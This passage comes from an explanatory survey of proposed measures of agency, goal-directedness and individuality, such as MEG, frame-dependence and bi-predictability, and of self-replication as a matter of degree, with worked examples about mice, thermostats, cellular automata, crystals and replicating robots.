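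This evidence is suggestive but has weaknesses. In open spaces, two of the four moves usually lead towards a goal, so many mistakes will look sensible on a wrong map by chance. The share of mistakes that looked sensible was 88 per cent on grids with few walls but only 37 per cent in mazes, where there is usually just one right move. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the true grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity directly, the model's choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they have not shown that the model uses the map they decoded. Still, the experiment identifies moves that are sensible on a wrong map, which both MEG and GD would count as plain mistakes.

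### How the rankings can disagree

The agent-or-device probability, MEG and GD can each give the highest score to a different system. Suppose researchers watch three mice each choose between left and right 20 times.

- Mouse A has a poor sense of smell. It goes to the cheese 16 times, which is the best it can do.
- Mouse B could find the cheese every time but is easily distracted, and goes to it 18 times.
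- Mouse C could also find it every time, and goes to it 19 times. Its cheese is always on the left, whereas the cheese for A and B changes sides at random.

The device description is that a mouse turns left with some fixed probability, wherever the cheese is. The agent description is that it heads for the cheese with some fixed probability. With the best-fitting probability for each description, and equal odds at the start, the results are:

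| | Mouse A | Mouse B | Mouse C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being an agent | 97.9% | 99.9% | 50% |
| MEG per choice, in nats | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Use of ability (GD) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Mouse B is the most certain to be an agent, because it follows the cheese from side to side more reliably than A. Mouse C has the highest MEG, because the goal of getting cheese predicts its choices best. But "it turns left" predicts them equally well, so the agent-or-device calculation can't be used to determine whether C cares about the cheese. Mouse A has the highest GD, because it makes full use of what little ability it has.

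All three rankings are valid, but they serve different purposes. The first helps decide whether to explain a system by its goals at all, and the second measures how well a particular goal predicts its behaviour. The third is the most useful for deciding whether a system that performs poorly lacks ability or is not applying it, but it requires testing the system's abilities separately, which is much easier with a language model than with an amoeba.

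The researchers could learn more about mouse C by moving its cheese to the right. If the mouse kept turning left, its MEG for cheese would drop to zero once the cheese had been on each side equally often. The scores therefore depend on which situations, goals and rival descriptions researchers include. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

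## Whether a degree of agency belongs to the system or to the observer

Researchers can change a system's score for agency just by describing the system differently. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that no measure can avoid this, because any measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. The frame is a set of four choices that someone has to make before assessing the system.

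### Four choices about a thermostat

The choices correspond to four conditions that Abel and colleagues take largely from a 2009 definition by Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behaviour to pursue that goal. Under the definition, a system either is an agent or is not, but anyone who measures agency by degree has to make the same choices.

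The first choice is where to draw the system's boundary. A thermostat could be just the control unit on the wall, or the unit and the boiler. If the boiler is outside the boundary, the thermostat's action is to send a signal, and if it is inside, the action is to heat the room. Abel and colleagues cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. For a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network or only its last few layers, and where it lies can even affect which policy is best.

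An agent must also be the source of its action. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. To tell such cases apart, Abel and colleagues use a test from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a cooler. The thermostat still switches the cooler on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. If its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on which causal variables a researcher includes.

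Almost any behaviour fits some goal. The behaviour of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 °C fits the goal of keeping it at 20 °C, and a rock's behaviour fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour, because it makes no action better than another. Separating meaningful goals from trivial ones therefore takes a further principle, such as preferring simple goals or asking, as Dennett does, whether the goal helps predict what the system does.

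Whether a thermostat adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. It turns the heating on when the room cools, so it adapts if any change in output counts. It does not adapt if only a change in its rule for switching the heating counts, because that rule stays the same.

Abel and colleagues call these choices "arbitrary", and acknowledge that their argument is philosophical and not yet a formal proof. Their examples show that two plausible frames can give different answers about the same system, but not that any answer can be justified for any system. If the broken thermostat never changes its output, it does not adapt, whichever changes count as adaptation. To get a different answer, someone would have to move the system's boundary to include something that does respond, such as the person who repairs it.

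Some descriptions are also wrong. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design for learning programs in which an "actor" chooses actions on the advice of a "critic", which estimates how much reward each action will bring. A detailed causal diagram shows these as two agents, one trying to follow the advice and the other trying to make it accurate. A coarser diagram shows them as a single agent that seeks reward. Both diagrams are accurate. A third diagram, which treats only the critic as an agent, wrongly implies that the program is not trying to influence its reward. Experiments that change how each part works would reveal the error.

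### Relative like velocity or like solubility

Velocity is also relative to a frame of reference, but it is not arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h relative to a train travelling at 100 km/h, the passenger is moving at 105 km/h relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and adding or subtracting the train's speed converts one to the other. In both frames, the passenger is moving 5 km/h faster than someone in a seat.

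Agency has no such conversion rule, and a change of frame can reverse the order of two systems. Take maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. Suppose one thermostat works perfectly and another is stuck with the heating on, and the room is too cold on half the occasions when they could switch. Their scores per decision, in nats, depend on the goal:

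| | Keep the room near the setting | Keep the heating on |
|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 0.69 | 0 |
| Stuck thermostat | 0 | 0.69 |

A degree of agency is therefore more like solubility than velocity. Salt dissolves well in water and hardly at all in oil, while vitamin E does the reverse, so which is more soluble depends on the liquid. No simple rule converts solubility in one liquid to solubility in the other, but anyone who repeats the measurement with the same liquid gets the same result. Likewise, the working thermostat's 0.69 is a fact about how it behaves in relation to room temperature, whoever does the calculation.

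A score becomes arbitrary when researchers don't state the frame, or when they pick one because it gives the answer they want. The research question often determines which frame to use. An engineer checking whether the heating works has good reason to measure against temperature rather than the position of the switch. MacDermott and colleagues give a more general reason to avoid goals like the switch position. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal defined by its own actions, so such scores reveal very little. For example, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be informative. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a rule for choosing the one that best predicts or explains behaviour.

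### Missing cheese, stones and black holes

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and reject objective measurement altogether. Most of their cases are variations on MacDermott and colleagues' example of a mouse and cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese. Wandering at random is then as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so they object that the definition would make every agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence. In fact MEG gives zero in such cases, as it does for the cockerel, whose crowing has no effect on the sunrise. They reply that all behaviours then get the same score and so are equally goal-directed. That is true, but the shared score is zero, so none of the behaviours counts as goal-directed towards the cheese.

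A stone in place of the mouse also has a MEG of zero. It has only one option, so an observer can predict its behaviour with certainty without assuming any goal. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the existing definition may already cover this case. They are less sure about a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, because they think that case depends on what it means to affect a utility function. But both moves end the same way, so they have the same utility and MEG is again zero. It could be above zero only if the utility function included something the mouse can change, such as how soon it reaches the black hole.

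Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' ratio, which compares a system's result with the best its abilities allow, might handle such cases. In all three, however, the actual, random and best results are the same, so the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. This is reasonable, since watching the system in these conditions cannot show what it is trying to do.

MEG has a limitation when the cheese is missing. A mouse that searches the empty grid as hard as it can gets a MEG of zero for cheese, the same as a mouse with no interest in cheese. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to put some cheese back or look for signs of the goal inside the mouse. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for goal-directedness does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

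### Two mice and many descriptions of one goal

In another case, two mice smell the same cheese, watch each other and move simultaneously. If each mouse's move depends on the other's, the causal diagram contains a loop, and the usual way of calculating probabilities from such diagrams fails. Giving each moment a separate entry removes the loop, because mice that move simultaneously can react only to each other's earlier moves or to what they expect the other to do. Each mouse's decision rule may still depend on the other's, and the diagrams of Kenton and colleagues allow loops between decision rules.

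Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the calculation needed to find the best strategies for both mice grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical problem, but it does not show that the answer depends on the observer. A quantity can be very hard to determine and still be the same for every observer, as the number of fish in the sea is.

A researcher can avoid much of the calculation by treating the second mouse's policy as part of the first mouse's environment. The score then depends on whether the second mouse would keep that policy or react to changes in the first mouse's behaviour. For example, a mouse might run away from the cheese to mislead its rival, which looks like a mistake unless the model includes a rival that can be misled. The researcher therefore has to state how the rival behaves.

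The hardest problem for existing definitions is that people can describe a goal more or less finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Measures like MEG can separate two of these descriptions if the descriptions predict different behaviour in some test. Suppose a researcher puts cheddar on one side and brie on the other, and the mouse goes to the cheddar 80 per cent of the time. The goal of getting cheddar then scores 0.19 nats, while the goal of getting any cheese scores zero because both sides satisfy it. The mouse might still want only one brand of cheddar, or want it only today, and no finite series of tests can exclude every finer description. This is a good reason to score named goals rather than "the" goal of a system, but a weaker reason to give up on objectivity, since no finite set of observations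 excludes every rival to a scientific hypothesis either.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the system does not solve the problem, because systems with the same goal can differ internally. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The program did no better than chance. However, someone could usually identify the task by running the network on a few examples, and the network's answers come entirely from its weights, so the weights must contain the information. The experiment shows only that the information is hard to read in this way.

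Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement reveals only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it, although they accept that the measures can be useful in suitable settings. This conclusion is compatible with objective measurement as long as researchers state the framework. Solubility, for example, can be measured objectively even though it is a relation between a substance and a liquid.

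### Three classes of information processing

Other researchers have tried to base judgments of agency on a system's internal workings, so that they do not depend on the observer's perspective. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems into three classes. In its equations, I is the input, R is the output and ε is random noise.

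| Class | Equation | How the system handles input | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | R = αI + ε | Multiplies it by a factor α that does not depend on the input, with no memory | A simple reflex |
| II | R = T[I] + ε | Transforms it by a fixed rule T, which can use stored information | A memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it |
| III | Rₜ = Tₜ[Iₜ] + εₜ, with Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, Rₜ) | Transforms it by a rule that changes, through G, as a result of the system's own output | A network of living neurons |

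Kagan and colleagues argue that a system with a fixed rule only reacts, however complicated its reactions are. An agent, in their view, must be able to change how it handles information as a result of its own past activity, so only Class III systems can be agents. They present this ability as necessary but not sufficient for agency.

They tested the idea on simulations of a thermostatic switch, an ordinary memristor and a memristor that slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. One test plots output against input as the input rises and falls. A system with memory traces a loop, because its output depends on what came before. If the loop drifts over time, the rule linking input to output seems to be changing. A second test measures the delay between a change of sign in the input and the matching change in the output. The switch had no loop and no delay, the ordinary memristor had a fixed loop and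 a constant delay, and the adjusting memristor had a drifting loop and a growing delay.

In a third test, Kagan and colleagues fitted a straight line relating output to input in four-second windows, and took a changing slope as a sign of adaptation. The slope changed for the adjusting memristor, but the input also sped up during the test, from one cycle every ten seconds to ten cycles per second. An electrical filter that blocks slow signals and passes fast ones would also show a rising slope, even though its rule never changes. This test therefore cannot identify Class III systems by itself.

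The treatment of thermostats shows how unclear the classes are. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, but engineers use both terms for a controller that is either fully on or fully off. Class I also requires that someone could work out the input from the output, apart from noise, and nobody can work out a room's temperature just from knowing that the heating is on. The simulated switch turned on and off on a timer, regardless of its input.

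A more basic difficulty is that the class depends on what counts as the rule and what counts as stored information. A thermostat might lower its setting by 0.1 °C each time it turns the heating on. If the setting is part of the rule ("heat below 20 °C"), the thermostat's output changes its rule, which puts it in Class III. If the setting is stored information, the rule is always "heat below the stored number, then reduce that number by 0.1", and the thermostat is in Class II. Any Class III system with a fixed G can be redescribed as Class II in the same way. A language model's replies become part of the text it works from, so its class depends on whether that text counts as part of its rule.

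In a footnote replying to Abel and colleagues, Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence "makes agency a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", so agency could no longer be objective. They want to avoid this consequence, but objecting to it does not show that the argument for frame-dependence is mistaken. Their own classes still depend on a choice of variables, though the drift of a loop in a particular experiment is as objective as any other measurement.

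Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, also look for agency in a system's own mechanism, because predicting behaviour from outside does not explain what causes it. They distinguish four levels: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and full self-determination, in which the agent itself starts its actions. To explain the last level, they propose that beliefs and desires can follow laws of their own without breaking the laws that govern the brain's physical parts. But they take the boundary between the system and its environment as given, so their theory still depends on a choice of where to draw it.

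### Bi-predictability

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, propose a measure that they describe as intrinsic to any interaction. It uses the state or observation a system acts on (S), its action (A) and the resulting state (S′). Bi-predictability, P, is the share of the total uncertainty in these three that the outcome has in common with what came before:

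P = MI(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)).

H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. MI is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing S and A reduces the uncertainty about S′.

P cannot exceed 0.5 in any system that ordinary probability describes. The mutual information is at most H(S′), and also at most H(S) + H(A). The denominator is the sum of these two limits, so the mutual information is at most half of it. Quantum systems can reach 1, because entangled particles can share more information than ordinary probability allows.

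Suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, and nobody touches it. Its present state determines its next one, so P = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. Now suppose a machine tosses a coin and presses the lamp's switch whenever the coin lands heads. The lamp's present state and the coin together still determine its next state, but the action adds one bit of uncertainty, so P = 1 / (1 + 1 + 1), or about 0.33.

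Hafez and colleagues define agency by three conditions. Choice means that the state does not completely determine the action. Effect means that the action changes what happens next. Asymmetry means that predicting the outcome from the state and action leaves a different amount of uncertainty from working backwards, so that the difference

ΔH = H(S′ | S, A) − H(S, A | S′)

is not zero.

| System | P | ΔH in bits |
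|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum (600 simulations) | 0.47 to 0.48 | About 0 |
| 21 trained programs, each controlling a simulated running robot | 0.33 | −0.56 |
| Lamp and coin (calculated) | 0.33 | −1 |

*The Informational Cost of Agency*, a follow-up by Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), interprets values of P near one third as a sign of agency. The lamp suggests a simpler explanation. P is exactly one third whenever the state, action and outcome are equally uncertain and the state and action determine the outcome. The theory implies that P is below 0.5 if actions depend on observations, but not how far below. P is also below 0.5 when actions are random or outcomes are noisy.

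The lamp machine meets all three conditions for agency, although its actions do not depend on whether the lamp is on. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position fails the choice condition, however well it plays. The evidence that language models choose is that they select words partly at random. Turning off this randomness would remove a model's agency by this definition, even though the model would still pursue the same tasks.

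The asymmetry condition adds little to the choice condition. By the rules of entropy, ΔH equals H(S′) − H(S, A). If the state is as uncertain after the action as before it, which is roughly true over many steps of steady operation, ΔH becomes −H(A | S), the negative of the amount of choice. A pendulum with no action variable has a ΔH near zero for the same reason. This result confirms that the calculation works, but not that the measure has detected an absence of agency.

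The pendulum can even count as an agent if a researcher relabels its variables. Suppose the researcher calls the motion of the upper arm the state and the motion of the lower arm the action. The position and speed of the upper arm do not fully determine those of the lower arm, so there is choice. The lower arm affects how the upper arm moves next, so there is an effect, and asymmetry follows. The pendulum itself has not changed, so bi-predictability still depends on which variables the researcher chooses.

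The values also depend on how finely researchers record the variables. For the robot, Hafez and colleagues sorted each variable into three ranges, because four gave unreliable estimates of entropy, and then combined the variables by body part. They also had a small language model converse with three larger ones, and calculated P from how often each word fragment occurred. P followed a standard measure of similarity between texts in 85 per cent of the test conditions but followed ratings of the replies' quality in only 44 per cent, so it seems to track the structure of a conversation more than its quality.

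P may be more useful as a warning signal than as a measure of agency. When Hafez and colleagues disturbed the robot, for example by adding noise to its sensors, P and three related quantities together detected 89 per cent of the disturbances, while a fall or rise in reward detected 44 per cent. The median detection time was also shorter, at 42 time windows instead of 184. Some of these detections may be false alarms, because a disturbance counted as detected once any of the four quantities moved more than three standard deviations from its usual value. With four quantities monitored over about 700 overlapping windows, there are many chances for that to happen by accident.

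Hafez and colleagues also conclude that current AI has agency but not intelligence. By their definition, an intelligent system must learn, monitor its own P, and change what it can observe, do and bring about. The programs they tested had learned but did not calculate P, and designers had fixed what the programs could observe and do. This conclusion depends almost entirely on the definition. Adding a small program that calculates P would meet the monitoring condition without making the system better at solving problems. An AI agent that writes itself a new tool also extends what it can do, so more capable systems may already be able to meet the last condition. Hafez and colleagues point out that the thalamus, a part of the human brain, receives copies of both sensory and motor signals, but they do not claim that it calculates P, so it is unclear whether people would count as intelligent under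 this definition.

### Being an individual by degree

To use most of these measures, someone has to say where the system ends. *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020) tries to find the boundary from data. Membranes and reproduction are unreliable guides. Most worker ants do not reproduce, a virus needs its host's machinery to copy itself, and a human body contains about as many microbes as human cells. The method is meant to work even for visitors to another planet who don't know what kind of life to expect. The paper proposes that an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. A collection can carry more or less information, so individuality becomes a matter of degree.

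Their three measures use the state of the system, S, and of its environment, E, at successive steps n and n + 1:

- Organismal individuality, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ), is how much the system's present state reveals about its next one.
- Colonial individuality, I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ), is how much the system's state adds for someone who already knows the state of the environment.
- Environmental determination, I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ), is how much the environment's state adds for someone who already knows the state of the system.

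A two-state system is enough to show how they differ. In the first three rows, a new coin toss determines the environment at every step.

| What the system does | Organismal | Colonial | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between its states, whatever the environment does | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Copies the environment | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Changes state only when the coin lands heads | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
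| Alternates in step with an environment that also alternates | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

The last row resembles an animal that wakes and sleeps with day and night. The animal's current state helps predict its future, but so does its environment. Krakauer and colleagues associate high organismal scores with organisms that have adapted to their environment in this way, and high colonial scores with groups such as microbes, which regulate themselves through continual interaction with their surroundings. A vortex in a heated fluid depends mainly on its environment.

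A researcher could look for a system's boundary by adding parts of the environment and checking whether the scores rise. However, Krakauer and colleagues show that the organismal and colonial scores never fall as the system grows. Adding an unrelated wall clock to a cat, for example, raises the organismal score, because the clock carries information from its own past into its own future. Taken literally, the method would keep adding things until the system included everything. Krakauer and colleagues say that precise boundaries would require a penalty for size, but they do not set one. The boundary would depend on the penalty chosen, which might be high enough to exclude the cat's tail or low enough to include the clock.

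Which individuals are found also depends on the time step. A cat's state a second from now can be predicted well from its current state, but its state in a century almost not at all. Krakauer and colleagues hope that algorithms will eventually find suitable variables, boundaries and time scales together. Until then, researchers can vary all of these, along with the penalty on size, and see which individuals keep appearing. A cat would probably stand out under most settings. An ant colony might appear as one individual at some settings and as thousands at others, and the theory allows both answers because individuals can exist inside larger ones.

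## Self-replication as a matter of degree

Counting copies requires deciding what counts as one individual. A growing crystal is still one crystal, but it contains more and more repetitions of the same pattern, whereas a growing baby does not contain more and more copies of itself. A yes-or-no definition of self-replication also has to specify how closely a copy must match the original and how much of the copying the original must do itself. Both vary by degree, and attempts to set a threshold for either have excluded clear cases or admitted absurd ones.

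### Why yes-or-no definitions failed

No physical copy is perfect. Adams and Lipson (2009), in *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena*, point out that a definition of self-replication requiring the same molecules in the same arrangement would exclude bacteria, because some of their contents float about. A looser definition might only require a copy to match a blueprint within certain tolerances. That would cover machines, but also animals that have genetically identical young without mating, which people usually say reproduce rather than replicate. Adams and Lipson therefore treat exact replication as a limit that reproduction approaches as the offspring become more like the parent.

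It is harder to say how much of the copying the original must do itself. The mathematician John von Neumann studied self-replication in the 1940s by designing a machine inside a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at each step by a fixed rule based on their neighbours' states. Suppose the rule is that a cell switches on if any of its neighbours is on. A single cell that is on will soon fill the grid with copies of itself, although it does nothing except stay on.

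In 1962 Edward Moore proposed that a pattern on an otherwise empty, infinite grid is self-replicating if, given enough time, it produces any chosen number of copies. The spreading cell meets this criterion. *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata* (Langton, 1984) discusses a rule under which every pattern meets it. Under this rule, a cell is on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its four neighbours are on now. After eight steps, any pattern up to eight cells wide and high turns into five separate copies. Langton objects that such a pattern does not reproduce itself, because the copying is due entirely to the grid's rule. Moore's criterion also excludes every real animal, since food and space always run out.

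Arthur Burks, who completed von Neumann's design after his death, proposed as a minimum level of complexity that a self-reproducing automaton should also be able to carry out any computation. This excludes the spreading cell, but also every known natural replicator. Langton had raised this objection to a closely related requirement, that a replicator be able to build anything described to it. Nobody has shown that any organism can do that, and the earliest self-replicating molecules almost certainly could not. Adams and Lipson apply the objection to Burks's requirement, and it is just as strong there.

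General computing ability does not guarantee self-replication either. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) constructs a cellular automaton that can contain a general-purpose computer and proves that it cannot contain a non-trivial self-replicator. Its computing elements halt whenever they meet each other or reach a cell that another element has marked, so they cannot pass on the information a copy would need.

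Langton's own criterion is that the parent must direct the copying, using its stored information both as instructions to carry out and as data to copy. Von Neumann's machine does this, and so do living cells, which follow their genes to make proteins and copy the genes for their offspring. Langton's example is a small square loop of grid cells with eight signals circulating inside it. Six signals each lengthen an arm by one cell, and the other two together make it turn a corner. Each circuit of the signals builds one side and one corner, so after four circuits the arm closes into a new loop.

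Langton's loop is far simpler than a computer, but it is still unclear where trivial copying ends. Byl (1989), in *Self-Reproduction in Small Cellular Automata*, found much simpler structures that meet Langton's criteria, and other researchers simplified the loop further. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, doubt that the smallest of these replicators are non-trivial compared with cases like the spreading cell. There is no obvious point in the series where copying becomes trivial, which is what one would expect if the original's share of the work is a matter of degree.

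### Future presence with and without the system

Adams and Lipson replace the yes-or-no question with a number they call self-replicability, which measures how much a system's presence now raises the future presence of similar systems. They define it using three terms:

- The context is the complete state of the system and its surroundings at the start.
- The tolerance is how much something can differ from the system and still count as a copy.
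- The presence is the probability that a randomly chosen part of the context is a copy within the tolerance. In simple cases this is the number of copies divided by the number of parts.

The next step is to compare a context that contains the system with one that is as similar as possible but does not. Both develop by the same laws, and the presence at every future moment is added up for each:

R = ln(total future presence with the system / total future presence without it).

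The null model is the context without the system, so copies that would have appeared anyway don't raise R. R is 0 if the system makes no difference, and negative if it makes similar systems rarer. An R of 1 means about 2.7 times as much future presence, and an R of 2 about 7.4 times. Adams and Lipson use a logarithm because many populations grow exponentially, and a slightly earlier start could otherwise produce an arbitrarily large difference.

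The tolerance can greatly affect the result. Suppose a baker adds a particular strain of yeast to dough in which wild yeast would grow anyway. If only the added strain counts as a copy, R is very high, because almost none of that strain would be in the dough otherwise. If any yeast counts, R is close to zero.

### A ring of seven cells

Adams and Lipson's simplest example is a ring of seven cells, each either filled or hollow. At each step, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The system of interest is a row of three filled cells. The ring starts with four filled cells in a row. The comparison ring is the same except that one of the middle two of those cells is hollow, so it has no row of three filled cells.

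The first ring goes through 14 arrangements and then repeats, while the second alternates between two. (Arrangements that differ only by rotation or reflection count as the same.) In 14 steps, three filled cells in a row appear 13 times in the first ring and 7 times in the second. Both rings repeat forever, so the long-run ratio is also 13 to 7, which gives R = ln(13/7) = 0.62.

Adams and Lipson warn that emptying a cell at the end of the row, instead of one in the middle, gives an R of zero, because the three filled cells left in a row still form the pattern. Even with a proper comparison, R is also zero if the ring starts with only three filled cells. Emptying any one of them leaves an arrangement that belongs to the same 14-step cycle, so the pattern appears equally often in both rings in the long run. The score of 0.62 therefore depends on the fourth filled cell, which is part of the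 context and not of the pattern.

Relative to a completely hollow ring, R is instead ln(13/49) = −1.33, because the ring fills up at every second step and the pattern therefore appears 49 times in 14 steps. In a similar ring of five cells, the three-cell pattern no longer has a positive score.

### Seeding a crystal

Adams and Lipson also model crystals growing in a solution. Once a crystal has started, the amount of it grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, at each step. Without a seed crystal, one forms spontaneously with probability c per step. A crystal that starts s steps late is always smaller by a factor of eˢ, and averaging over all the possible delays gives

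R = ln(1 − 1/ln(1 − c)).

If c is 0.1, ln(1 − c) is −0.105, so the bracket is 1 + 9.5 = 10.5 and R is 2.35.

| Chance of spontaneous formation per step | Amount of crystal with a seed, relative to without | R |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | About 1,000 times | 6.91 |
| 0.1 | 10.5 times | 2.35 |
| 0.999 | 1.14 times | 0.14 |

The less likely a crystal is to form quickly by itself, the more difference a seed makes. The growth rate also matters. When c is 0.1, doubling it would raise R from 2.35 to 3.0.

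The formula assumes that the solution never runs out. In a real beaker, the seeded and unseeded solutions would eventually contain the same amount of crystal, and the head start would matter less and less. If a seeded solution fills with crystal after 20 steps and c is 0.1, an unseeded one fills about 9.5 steps later on average. R is about 0.01 over the first 1,000 steps and zero over the whole future. A time limit would preserve the difference, but the score would depend on the limit.

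### Penrose's blocks and infinite scores

L. S. Penrose designed mechanical units that replicate when someone shakes them in a row. Two units that lean the same way can hook together. Neutral units that bump into the pair then lean the same way and join it, and when the group reaches four, it splits into two pairs. Penrose shaped the units so that neutral ones never form a pair by themselves, which means there will never be any pairs without a first one. Calculating R therefore means dividing by zero, and Adams and Lipson treat the result as infinite.

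To get a finite score, Adams and Lipson simulated units with slightly rounded ends, so that two neutral units had a 1 per cent chance of pairing up when they collided. These pairs were equally likely to lean left or right, so a row with no starting pair ended up half right-leaning on average. Adams and Lipson then added a right-leaning pair at different places in the row, always starting the collisions from the left.

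| Position of the starting pair | Right-leaning at the end, row of 25 | R | Right-leaning at the end, row of 400 | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 100% | 0.69 | 100% | 0.69 |
| Middle | 98% | 0.67 | 85% | 0.53 |
| Right end | 95% | 0.64 | 62% | 0.22 |

The starting pair is the same throughout the table, so all the differences come from its position and the number of units around it. In a very long row of units, a pair at the right end has an R of zero because other pairs use up almost all the neutral units before it can reach them.

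Rounding the ends lowered R from infinity to at most 0.69, and a one-in-a-billion chance of spontaneous pairing would do the same. A row without a starting pair would eventually end up half right-leaning on average. Since no row can be more than 100 per cent right-leaning, the ratio is at most 2, and R is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. An infinite score may therefore reflect a decision to treat a very rare event as impossible, and is a poor measure of how well the system copies itself.

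Infinite scores also prevent comparisons between many of the most interesting replicators. If amoebas and flatworms never arise in a pond unless someone puts them there, both score infinity and can't be ranked. One of Adams and Lipson's definitions leaves R undefined in such cases, which also rules out a comparison. The spreading cell scores infinity too on an otherwise empty grid, because no cell would ever switch on without it. Adams and Lipson hoped that trivial replicators would get low scores, as patterns of light pulses did in their model of an optical fibre ring, but the spreading cell shows that they don't always.

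An object can also score on R by lasting a long time. Suppose a stone will one day roll into a field and stay there forever. If someone puts a similar stone in the field now, the field will eventually hold two stones instead of one, so R is ln 2, or about 0.69. This is higher than the score for the ring's pattern, although no stone has copied anything. Leaving the original out of the count would solve the problem for stones, but in a growing crystal it is unclear which piece of the pattern is the original.

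### Hares, viruses and their surroundings

Adams and Lipson have a better way to compare how trivial replicators are, by the context each one needs to reach a given R. A cell needs raw materials and energy. A virus needs these and also a cell whose machinery it can use, so it is the more trivial replicator. This gives only a partial order. For example, a cactus needs dry ground and a water lily needs a pond, so neither plant's needs include the other's and the two can't be ranked.

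The same system can also score very differently in different places. Snowshoe hares replicate well in a northern forest, badly in a desert and not at all in deep space. A profile with a score for each place is more informative than an average, which would depend on the mix of places a researcher included. A value of R therefore needs its context stated, as does a degree of agency, which depends on a reference frame.

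Some comparisons are possible without calculating R. Adams and Lipson consider robots that are made of identical cubes and build copies of themselves from a supply of cubes. If a robot of eight cubes and a robot of four replicate equally fast in the same context, the larger one has the higher R because it is less likely to form by chance. If two robots are equally likely to form by chance, the faster one has the higher R. But if the smaller robot is faster, these rules don't determine which has the higher R.

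### How much the replicator does itself

R does not depend on what does the copying. A page in a busy office can have a high R even though the photocopier does all the work. Lee and Chirikjian (2007), in *Robotic self-replication*, instead measure the replicator's own complexity. They built a robot that assembles six modules into a working copy of itself in surroundings they had partly prepared. They measure complexity by counting the active elements in each module and the connections between modules. Their degree of replication also depends on how complexity is distributed among the modules and how complex the whole robot is compared with its parts.

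For example, suppose two robots each have 60 active elements. One builds its copies from six modules of ten elements each, and the other from two modules of 55 and 5 elements. The finished copies may be equally complex, but the second robot does much less of the construction because it starts with a module that is almost a complete robot. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) notes that a bacterium seems to copy itself by magic, because its nutrients are invisible to the naked eye. Those nutrients include amino acids and other complex molecules, so the bacterium also builds its copy from parts that are already complex.

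The two approaches can give very different results for the same machine. Adams and Lipson discuss an earlier Lego robot that could copy itself if it had a track to follow and parts in the right places. Its R should be high in those surroundings and close to zero anywhere else, but a measure of its design would not change. The approaches also treat human help differently. R is the same whether a person or an automatic feeder keeps refilling a robot's supply of parts, but Chirikjian's group does not call a system self-replicating if an outside agent controls any part of the process. An ecologist who wants to know whether an animal will spread needs something like R, while an engineer planning a factory that builds other factories from raw materials also needs to know how much of the work the factory can do itself.

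In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) classify replicators along many dimensions, twelve of which concern information. One of these twelve is triviality, which they suggest measuring by dividing the number of bits needed to describe the replicator by the average number needed to describe one of its parts. A low ratio means that most of the information needed for copying is in the parts, the surroundings or the laws of physics.

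Freitas and Merkle count 26 corners in the shapes of the two types of block in Penrose's units. Each corner has two coordinates, and each coordinate takes 7 bits at an accuracy of 1 per cent, so the two blocks take 364 bits to describe. The average block takes 182 bits, so the ratio of the whole description to that of the average part is only 2. A machine that took a million bits to describe, made of parts that took 100 bits each, would have a ratio of 10,000.

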